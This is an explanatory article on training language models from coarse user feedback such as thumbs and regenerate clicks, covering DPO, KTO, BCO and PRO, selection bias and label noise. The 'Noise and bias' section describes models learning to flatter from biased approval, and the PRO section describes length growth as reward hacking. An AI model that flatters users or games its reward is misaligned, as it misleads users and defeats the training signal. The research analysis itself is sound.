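# Training language models on coarse user feedback: regenerate clicks, dislikes and other weak signals

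## What coarse feedback is and what it can tell a training process

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. It then imitates example answers, and finally adjusts to people's judgements of its own answers. For this last stage, companies have mostly hired annotators to pick the better of two answers to the same question. Everyday users instead tap thumbs up or down, ask for another answer, complain in their next message, or close the window, and they rarely compare two answers.

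Coarse feedback is a sign or hint that a user liked or disliked a single response, with no comparison, score or reason. Users produce a lot of it with almost no effort, which makes it attractive as training data. But a single click mixes the effects of how good the answer was, how hard the question was, how generous the user felt, and whether the user tends to click at all.

### From rankings to silence

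*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, sorts feedback by form. Ordinal feedback ranks responses, as when an annotator chooses between two responses to the same prompt (a pairwise preference) or orders a longer list. Cardinal feedback scores each response individually, on one or more scales. Linguistic feedback rewrites the response or comments on it in words. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is cardinal feedback on a two-point scale. Researchers often call both pairwise preferences and thumbs "binary feedback", but what a model can learn from them differs greatly. In the narrower sense, a binary label marks one response as good (1) or bad (0).

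Feedback also differs in whether the user meant to give it. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumb rating or a heart, while implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a judgement.

| Signal | Kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of several responses | Explicit | How far apart the responses are |
| Pairwise preference | Explicit | Whether either response was any good |
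| Rating on a scale | Explicit | What this rater means by a 4 |
| Thumb or heart | Explicit | The reason for it |
| Complaint in the next message | In between | Whether the fault lay in the answer or in the question |
| Regenerate (asking for another response to the same prompt) | Implicit | Whether the first response was bad or the user was curious |
| Copying, continuing, leaving in silence | Implicit | Whether the user was content, bored or interrupted |

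Even a user's mouse movements and gaze can help predict which response they prefer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of paid workers who were questioning two chatbots side by side. Reward models given only the text predicted the worker's preferred response about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A classifier that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%. These workers had agreed to the recording and had to read and judge every answer, so a live product would probably yield a weaker signal.

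Explicit signals are scarce. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of users who react can differ widely from the share of messages that get a reaction. In the data from Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of users reacted at least once, but only 2.6% of the bot's messages got a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down. Users also send feedback for different reasons. When *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, 32 gave social or ethical concerns about ChatGPT as a motive. A thumbs-down from one of those users may have little to do with the answer they rated.

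### How preference training works

The standard method starts from a simple picture of a judge. Each response *y* to a prompt *x* has some worth *r(x, y)*, its reward. The judge perceives that worth with a random error and picks whichever response seems better. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, errors that follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) lead to the Bradley-Terry model:

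$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that one response wins against another depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A response whose reward is one unit higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is two units higher wins 88% of the time.

Nobody observes *r* directly. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs one number, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If *y_w* is the winner of a comparison and *y_l* the loser, the reward model minimises

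$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The language model itself, or policy, then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a brake the policy would drift towards odd text that the reward model has never seen and happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for distance from a frozen starting copy, the reference model:

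$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

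If one response has one more unit of reward than another, its odds relative to the other response increase by a factor of *e*^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so small errors in the reward model can have large effects when β is small.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They solved the last equation for the reward, which gives β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z(x)*. The term *Z(x)* sums over every possible response, so no one can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and in a comparison of two responses to one prompt it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the DPO loss:

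$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training on it raises the probability of winners relative to losers, with the largest adjustments where the policy ranks them in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues also state the general rule behind the cancellation, which is that adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

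### What a lone label leaves out

That rule protects pairwise data from much more than an awkward sum. Suppose that the chance of a thumbs-up depends on the worth of the response, on how easy the prompt is to satisfy, *a(x)*, and on how lenient user *u* feels at that moment, *b(u)*:

$$P(\text{up}\mid x,y,u) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) + a(x) + b(u)\big)$$

A single label reflects only the sum of the effects of the response, the prompt and the user. A thumbs-down on a tax question, for example, may come from a poor answer, from a question with no answer the user would have liked, or from a user having a bad day. When one user compares two responses to the same prompt, the effects of the prompt and the user are the same for both responses and cancel out.

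A score out of 100 can hold far more detail than a comparison, which yields a single bit, but scores were often much noisier in the experiments of *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points to calibration as one reason: some raters score more generously than others, and their habits shift over time. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down has both drawbacks, since it holds as little detail as a comparison and is as badly calibrated as a score.

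The format of feedback also changes what people attend to. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses and found that the two disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Not every disagreement is a reversal, because the count includes cases where only one of the two formats gave a verdict of "equal". Annotators tended to give denser responses higher ratings, but to favour accuracy when they saw two responses together.

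*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for about 26% of the variation in ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. In the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, the share was close to zero, so the size of the problem depends heavily on how people collected the data.

A reward model can remove part of the confusion, because it takes the prompt as input and can learn what feedback a typical answer to such a prompt gets. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on thumbs ratings from unrelated conversations could also rank different responses to the same prompt. The user's leniency is harder to remove, since the reward model usually has no information about the user. Leniency averages out over many users only if strict and lenient users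 see the same kinds of responses.

Pairs also contain no evidence about whether an answer to one prompt was better than an answer to another, and a developer needs that evidence to keep the best 30% of a large mixed dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models to make this kind of selection. Models that learned each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than models that learned only differences within a prompt, although the within-prompt models were slightly better at ranking answers to a single prompt. People can also compare answers across prompts. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked annotators which of two answers served its own prompt better. Annotators agreed with one another in 62% of summary comparisons and 69% of dialogue comparisons, compared with 69% and 70% when both answers shared a prompt.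 KTO, a method that trains directly on binary labels, implicitly makes comparisons across prompts.

### How much information a click carries

Information theory gives a ceiling on what a signal can convey. If an event occurs with probability *p*, observing whether it happened yields on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A comparison that could go either way has *p* = 0.5 and yields 1 bit. A reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages yields about 0.011 bits per message, since nearly every observation is the expected silence. It takes some 88 messages to match one balanced comparison. At BlenderBot's rate of 2.6% for thumbs-up, the figure is about 0.17 bits.

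These figures are upper limits, and real comparisons convey much less. In the 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, a held-out annotator agreed with the majority of three others on 63% of comparisons. If 63% were also the chance that a comparison is correct, each one would convey only about 0.05 bits about which response is better. Rare clicks contain errors too, so the gap between the two kinds of data remains. But a service that handles a million messages a day could in principle collect 11,000 bits a day if users reacted to one message in a thousand, which helps explain the interest in this kind of feedback.

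A separate experiment gives a rough idea of how much the missing reason matters. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them, with feedback of varying detail. The smaller model repaired 49% of the answers with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. For the larger model the figures were 86%, 90%, 93% and 96%. The smaller model got about a third of the full gain, and the larger model 40%, from being told only that something was wrong. However, the feedback in this experiment was always correct, which real clicks may not be, and the models revised individual answers without any training.

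### Who clicks

Most users never react, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are good, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The log then holds 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so 44% of the feedback is positive even though 80% of the answers were good.

The true odds of a good answer are 800 to 200, or 4. Satisfied users are one fifth as likely to click as dissatisfied users, so the odds in the log are 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. With ten times the traffic, the log would contain 80 ups and 100 downs, and the share of ups would still be 44%.

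BlenderBot's log shows a similar gap. Thumbs-up ratings made up 54% of its thumbs feedback, while independent crowdworkers judged roughly four in five of the messages without a reaction to be good. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. To produce that gap, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The example comes from an earlier publication of the method the paper extends, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect elsewhere. Feedback need not always skew towards complaint. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses thumbs data for Anthropic's Claude, in which about 76% of ratings in October 2024 were positive.

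An operator who knew the two click rates could correct the distortion, but the log does not contain them. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated sparse thumbs feedback on a public dataset with known quality scores and tried several statistical corrections. The raw average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Corrections that used only vague assumptions about response rates missed by 22 to 33 points, and one that used rough outside knowledge of those rates missed by 4 to 13. The researchers suggest that an operator can get this knowledge from the feedback channel, but raw counts do not always provide it. In the example above, the log shows 10 downs to 8 ups, while the click rates are 5 to 1.

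A model can still learn from feedback that gives a wrong average, since every down in the example marks a bad answer. The harm comes when click rates differ between kinds of conversation. Suppose the 1,000 answers above are about programming, and add 1,000 small-talk answers, also 80% good. If 5% of the satisfied small-talk users click up and 1% of the dissatisfied click down, small talk gets 40 ups and 2 downs. That is 95% positive, compared with 44% for programming. A reward model trained on the combined log will learn that chattiness strongly predicts approval, although both kinds of answer were equally good. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, raises the same worry about comparing tasks by their thumbs, because people who do some kinds of work may be harsher critics. The researchers added a separate check of whether the assistant had completed the task.

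### Noise and bias

Errors in feedback come in two kinds, and they call for different remedies. Random noise is the simpler one. Suppose that each label flips with probability *e*, whatever the content: a thumb slips, or a user misreads. An answer that would have earned a thumbs-up with probability *p* now earns one with probability

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If a fraction *e* of labels are flipped at random, the measured gap between good and bad answers shrinks to 1 − 2*e* of its true size. The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the noise multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2*e*)². A developer needs about 1.6 times as much data at *e* = 0.1, 6.25 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, so no amount of data is enough.

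Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a matching result for pairwise training. Under simplifying assumptions about the policy, the error of their method grows at most as 1/(1 − 2*e*) times √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of comparisons. Holding the error bound fixed gives the same inverse-square cost. Their method changes the DPO loss so that the flips cancel on average:

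$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l) - e\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

The first term treats the recorded winner as correct, and the second subtracts what flipped labels would have contributed. In tests with added noise, this method was more robust than ordinary DPO. The proof assumes that *e* is known, though in practice developers would have to tune it. More importantly, it assumes that *e* is the same for every comparison.

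Systematic bias breaks that last assumption. Suppose users approve of a correct but unwelcome answer 50% of the time and of a flattering, wrong one 60% of the time. A model trained on a hundred labels may miss the difference, but one trained on a million will confidently learn to flatter. More data gives a more precise estimate of what users click on, but it doesn't correct for their preference for flattering answers over correct ones.

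*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an example from real logs in which a user praised a chatbot for harmful replies after getting around its safeguards. A procedure that corrects randomly flipped labels would not help here, because the user meant the praise. *Who's in Charge?* found a broader tendency for conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting their picture of reality, to get more thumbs-up than the baseline.

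### The precedent of clicks, and the appeal of the data

Search engines and recommender systems had these problems long before chatbots did. They learn from clicks, but people can click only on what the system shows them, and they click most often near the top of the page. One standard remedy is to weight each observation by the inverse of its chance of appearing in the log. In the thumbs example, each thumbs-up would count 100 times and each thumbs-down 20 times, which restores the true counts of 800 and 200. A search engine can estimate these chances by shuffling some results at random, but a chatbot usually shows only one answer and has no similar way to randomise a user's willingness to react.

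Companies still want this data because annotation is expensive at scale, while users supply reactions for free every day on whatever they are currently asking about. Bansal and colleagues paid $720 for 2,000 human comparisons in their cross-prompt study. Unlike hired annotators, users bring their own problems, know details that an annotator would have to guess, and find out later whether the code ran or the letter worked. Automated judges are an imperfect substitute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a strong model pairs of revised answers in which only the one written with feedback had repaired the planted fault. For revisions by the larger model, the judge picked the repaired answer only 55% of the time.

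## KTO: training directly on single good or bad labels

Training on single labels by simply raising the probability of every liked response and lowering that of every disliked one soon ruins a model. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) show why in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, using a response of a single token (a word or piece of a word). Whether training raises or lowers the token's score, it pushes with a strength of 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. The push on a liked token weakens from 0.5 to 0.1 as π rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the push on a disliked token strengthens from 0.5 to 0.9 as π falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Each drop in a disliked token's probability therefore speeds up the next, until the model collapses.

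DPO limits this because its updates shrink once the preferred response is far enough ahead of the rejected one. With a single label, there is no second response to compare against. The Cringe loss, which researchers at Meta published in 2022, creates a substitute. For each token of a disliked response, it draws an alternative from the model's own top predictions and trains the model to favour that instead. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, compares each response with a moving reference point, an idea from behavioural economics.

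### From gambles to a loss function

The prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point *z*₀, each further unit matters less than the last, and losses weigh more than gains. In 1992 the two psychologists wrote this as

$$v(z) = \begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{a} & \text{if } z \ge z_0\\ -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{a} & \text{if } z<z_0\end{cases}$$

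Experiments with monetary gambles gave median values of 0.88 for *a* and 2.25 for λ. With these values, losing $100 hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $100 pleases.

KTO replaces the sum of money with the implied reward of a response, which is the log ratio between the policy and the reference model:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the log ratio from the DPO loss, without the factor β. It is zero when training starts. A value of 2 means the policy is *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely as the reference model to write the response.

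For the reference point, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything else the model might have written. The average implied reward over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence from the reference model, so

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Computing this properly would mean generating fresh responses at every step, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of *m* examples and pairs each prompt with the next example's response, giving (*x*₁, *y*₂), (*x*₂, *y*₃) and so on, ending with (*x*ₘ, *y*₁). It uses the average log ratio of these mismatched pairs as *z*₀ for the whole batch, or zero if the average is negative. The researchers avoid the matched responses because annotators often picked them as notably good or bad, which gives them extreme rewards. They acknowledge that the estimate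 is biased. Training treats it as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

The power curve of 1992 causes numerical trouble in training, so KTO uses the logistic function σ, which also flattens out on both sides. The constant β sets how quickly it flattens. Two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones, take the place of λ:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

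$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

Here λ_y is whichever weight applies, and it is included only to keep the loss from going negative. The reference point *z*₀ discourages crude solutions because, if the policy drifts broadly from the reference model, *z*₀ rises along with the reward of the liked response and the loss barely improves.

### A worked example

If β is 0.1, both weights are 1, the log ratio is 2 and the reference point is 0.5, then β(*r* − *z*₀) is 0.15, and σ(0.15) is about 0.54. If the user liked the response, the value is 0.54 and the loss is 0.46. If the user disliked it, the value is σ(−0.15), or about 0.46, and the loss is 0.54.

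With equal weights of 1, the size of the gradient for this example is β times σ(1 − σ) times the size of the gradient of log π. The label determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability. The factor σ(1 − σ) can be at most 0.25, and here it is 0.249, so this example gets nearly the largest update possible.

Now suppose the log ratio is 30. This is plausible, since a 300-token response reaches that value if each token becomes about 10% more probable.

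| Label | Log ratio | Loss | Factor σ(1 − σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 2 | 0.46 | 0.249 |
| Disliked | 2 | 0.54 | 0.249 |
| Liked | 30 | 0.05 | 0.047 |
| Disliked | 30 | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| Liked | −30 | 0.95 | 0.043 |

A weak push makes sense for the liked response at 30 because the policy has already learned to favour it. The disliked response at 30 has a loss close to the maximum, but its push has also shrunk to a fifth. This limits the damage if the user clicked dislike by mistake, but if the user was right, the model keeps favouring a bad response that most needed correcting. Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise that KTO avoids fitting some noise but may also neglect necessary examples that are hard to learn.

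### What the 2024 experiments found

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on three public preference datasets. For KTO, they split each pair into one liked and one disliked response. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with answers from the datasets. When the models first went through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO then produced long, rambling answers that sometimes invented further exchanges with the user, while KTO left the average answer length roughly unchanged.

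The main result, that KTO matches or exceeds DPO from 1 to 30 billion parameters, is weaker for the smaller models. In an earlier comparison of DPO and three other methods in the same paper, preference training added virtually nothing to fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. KTO and DPO did not differ significantly among the Pythia models, but this is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, since neither may have had much effect.

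In that earlier comparison, the researchers also tested a crude version of PPO, the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. They ran it on the fixed dataset without a reward model, giving every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, although it was sensitive to its settings. This result first suggested to them that a good-or-bad signal might be enough.

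A log of real clicks rarely has equal numbers of likes and dislikes, so the researchers also discarded increasing shares of the liked responses. Discarding 90% left one like for every ten dislikes, and they raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama trained this way still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the data.

They then kept only one response per prompt to remove any trace of pairing, which cut the OpenAssistant training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting Mistral model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases, against 60.0% for DPO on all pairs and 65.2% for KTO on all responses. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the one-response version's lead over DPO could be chance. Human judges saw a clearer gap between KTO and DPO when both were trained on all the data. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred KTO's answers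 to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than KTO when a developer has preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit such data. A lower β and more passes over the data reduce that risk. They think KTO did well in their tests partly because public datasets mix many people's conflicting tastes.

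### Does prospect theory explain the results?

The best evidence for the psychological explanation comes from tests in which the researchers changed one part of the loss at a time. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by a language model, and measured accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
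|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with *z*₀ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with dislikes weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

Dropping the reference point lowered the score on each test by about four points, and changing the shape of the curve lowered scores more. On another test, multilingual question answering, KTO scored 31.2 and DPO scored 36.5. The scores are also unstable. For example, weighting likes by 1.33 instead of 1 lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score to 45.4. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little, but the S-shaped curve's advantage over the alternatives is large.

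KTO weights likes and dislikes equally by default. Doubling the weight on dislikes gave much worse results, although it is close to the factor of 2.25 that prospect theory uses for human loss aversion. When the numbers of likes and dislikes are unequal, the researchers recommend giving the likes between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the dislikes. This favours gains, whereas people deciding about money give more weight to losses. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, the researchers suggest giving dislikes more weight instead.

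Ethayarajh and colleagues also place KTO in a family of "human-aware losses" that includes DPO and PPO. In their tests, losses in the family did as well as or better than the two from outside it, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. A loss essentially belongs to the family if it rises or falls steadily with the implied reward relative to a reference point. It doesn't need loss aversion or any particular curvature, and DPO qualifies with a curve of a different shape, so the family's success is weak evidence about human psychology.

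A plainer explanation needs only the symmetry of the logistic curve. Suppose a fraction *p* of the labels on some kind of response are likes. With equal weights of 1 and *z*₀ held fixed, the average loss is

$$p\,(1-\sigma) + (1-p)\,\sigma = p + (1-2p)\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta-z_0)\big)$$

This is linear in σ, so training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the response if more than half the labels are likes, and by lowering it if fewer than half are. Random flips move *p* towards one half, but never past it if they affect fewer than half of the labels, so they slow KTO down without changing the direction of training. If the loss used log σ instead, the best value of σ would be *p* itself, and more random flips would move it closer to one half.

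The same formula makes KTO winner-takes-all. Approval of 60% eventually has the same effect as approval of 95%, because only the fading gradient stops the answer's probability from rising. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for two answers to one prompt on which people disagree. If 60% prefer answer A and β is 0.1, DPO settles where the odds of A over B are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times the reference model's odds, so B can remain more likely if the reference model favoured it by more than 58 to 1. KTO's update keeps shifting probability towards A. The comparison is a little uneven because it sets DPO's final state against the direction of KTO's next step, and DPO also moves towards A at first. The researchers point out that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

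"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" acknowledges that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. Prospect theory suggested the form of the loss, but a bounded, symmetric loss on noisy data explains the results at least as well as a model of the human mind does.

### Who labels, and why

KTO assumes that all labels come from users who judge alike, approving of a response when it beats the reference point. The loss has no term for how easy a prompt is to satisfy or how lenient a user is, and the reference point doesn't account for either because it measures how far the policy has moved. Such terms cancel in DPO, but Ethayarajh and colleagues show that adding a prompt-only quantity to the reward changes the values in KTO if the reference point stays fixed.

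In the earlier biased log, programming answers got 8 ups and 10 downs, while equally good small talk got 40 ups and 2 downs. With equal weights, KTO lowers the probability of typical programming answers, because only 44% of their labels are likes and the threshold is 50%. Users will still ask about programming, so the model has to write less typical answers instead. The recommended weights compensate for the surplus of likes in the whole log, but they raise the threshold to between 73% and 80%, so programming answers still fall below it.

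The loss also does not account for the reason behind a label, so training treats a dislike from a bored user, or a regenerate click from a curious one, as a judgment of the response. The 2024 experiments could not test how much this matters, because their labels came from datasets of comparisons and scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests in real deployments.

### BCO and the mix of prompts

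Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, reached a similar loss without any psychology. They train the policy as a classifier that separates liked from disliked responses, using the DPO reward *r* = β log(π/π_ref) as its score. For any liked response *y_w* and disliked response *y_l* to the same prompt,

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_w) \;-\; \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

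The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, in which each term involves only one response. The inequality holds because (1 + *e*^(−*r_w*))(1 + *e*^(*r_l*)) multiplies out to 1 + *e*^(*r_l* − *r_w*), whose logarithm is the DPO loss, plus the positive terms *e*^(−*r_w*) and *e*^(*r_l*). Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even when the logged feedback contains no pairs.

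The cross-entropy bound can be far above the DPO loss. If the liked response has a reward of 3 and the disliked one a reward of 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the cross-entropy is 1.36. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) lowers the bound by subtracting a shift δ from every reward, set halfway between the average reward of liked responses and that of disliked ones. In this example δ is 2, which reduces the bound to 0.63. The shift plays the same role as KTO's reference point, but its value is derived from the bound.

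A second change deals with the mix of prompts. The inequality compares responses to the same prompts, while in a real log the likes may come mostly from writing tasks and the dislikes from coding. BCO multiplies the loss on each disliked example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p^{+}(x)}{p^{-}(x)}$$

which is how common such prompts are among the likes relative to the dislikes. A small classifier estimates the ratio from the text of the prompt. In the example above, programming makes up 8 of 48 likes and 10 of 12 dislikes, so its weight is 0.2, and the weight for small talk is 5. Likes and dislikes then carry equal total weight within each topic, and the policy can no longer lower its loss by treating all programming answers as bad. The correction assumes that the two logs differ only in their prompts. It does nothing about harsh users, or about people who click only on certain kinds of answer.

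Jung and colleagues tested BCO on models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. On Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO, while cross-entropy with the shift performed about as well as DPO. To simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, they counted a helpfulness score of 5 in UltraFeedback as a like and anything lower as a dislike. KTO failed to improve the smaller model on two of the three resulting datasets. The full BCO beat BCO without prompt weights on all three. In one test against answers from GPT-3.5, the small model won 12.2% of the time with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both.

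BCO's loss uses log σ, the curve that did badly in the KTO tests. BCO still succeeded with the shift, which suggests that the advantage of the S-shape depends on the rest of the method and the data.

### PRO and the drifting probabilities

DPO has a flaw that Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call likelihood underdetermination. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If training lowers both by the same amount, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability can shift to text that no one has labelled.

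KTO should avoid this, since its loss depends on the probability of each response by itself. But when Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with β = 0.1, the average length of KTO's responses grew from 113.6 to 235.6 during training and the win rate fell by 6.6 points. Growing length is a common sign of reward hacking. At better-tuned values of β, KTO clearly beat DPO.

They suspect that the fading gradient from the worked example is the cause. Late in training, updates on other data may have made a liked response much less probable, with a log ratio of, say, −30. KTO's factor is then 0.043. With log σ it would be 0.95, making the gradient towards recovering the response 22 times as strong. The property that protects KTO from mislabelled examples may therefore also stop it from relearning good ones. Guo and colleagues did not test this hypothesis separately.

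Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) rests on a rewriting of the DPO loss as two terms. One moves each response up or down according to its label, and the other holds all responses near the reference model. Ordinary DPO calculates the holding term from the labelled pair alone, which lets the two probabilities drift together. PRO restores the missing part by lumping all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is simply whatever the labelled ones leave over. For a single binary label the loss becomes, in essence,

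$$L = -\beta\,s\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(r)\big)$$

where *r* is again β log(π/π_ref), and *s* is +½ for a like and −½ for a dislike when the two are balanced. The last term compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(*r*), and it is zero only when *r* is zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(*r*) = ½ + *s*/α. At the researchers' usual α of 2.5, a liked response settles at σ(*r*) = 0.7, which for β = 0.1 is a log ratio of about 8.5. Under KTO a response that everyone likes has no such resting place.

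With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the best β for each method, the binary version of PRO scored 20.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO and 17.4% for KTO. AlpacaEval 2 tests general instructions and corrects for answer length. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, binary PRO scored 30.1, DPO 19.2 and KTO 25.7.

Guo and colleagues also tested more extreme imbalance than the 2024 paper had. When they removed 99% of the liked responses, both methods at first produced repeated, meaningless text. KTO won only 22.6% of comparisons and PRO 5.6%, and raising β did not fix the problem. Raising α to 17.5 brought PRO to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it reached on the full dataset, though this is the best of four settings and may somewhat overstate PRO's performance. When they instead removed 99% of the disliked responses, both methods won about 48% without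 such adjustment. A log with very few likes seems much harder to learn from than one with very few dislikes, and KTO's tolerance of a 1-to-10 ratio does not extend to 1 to 100.

Some of KTO's poor results may come from a low learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO, and they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶. Jung and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for every method, and Guo and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷. But KTO did well in the main 2024 comparisons, which also ran it at DPO's rate.

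### Personalising from binary labels

All these methods train one model for everyone, so disagreement between users looks like noise. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use these differences as the training signal in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*. They train a small add-on to the model for each person, treating that person's past writing as liked and other people's as disliked.

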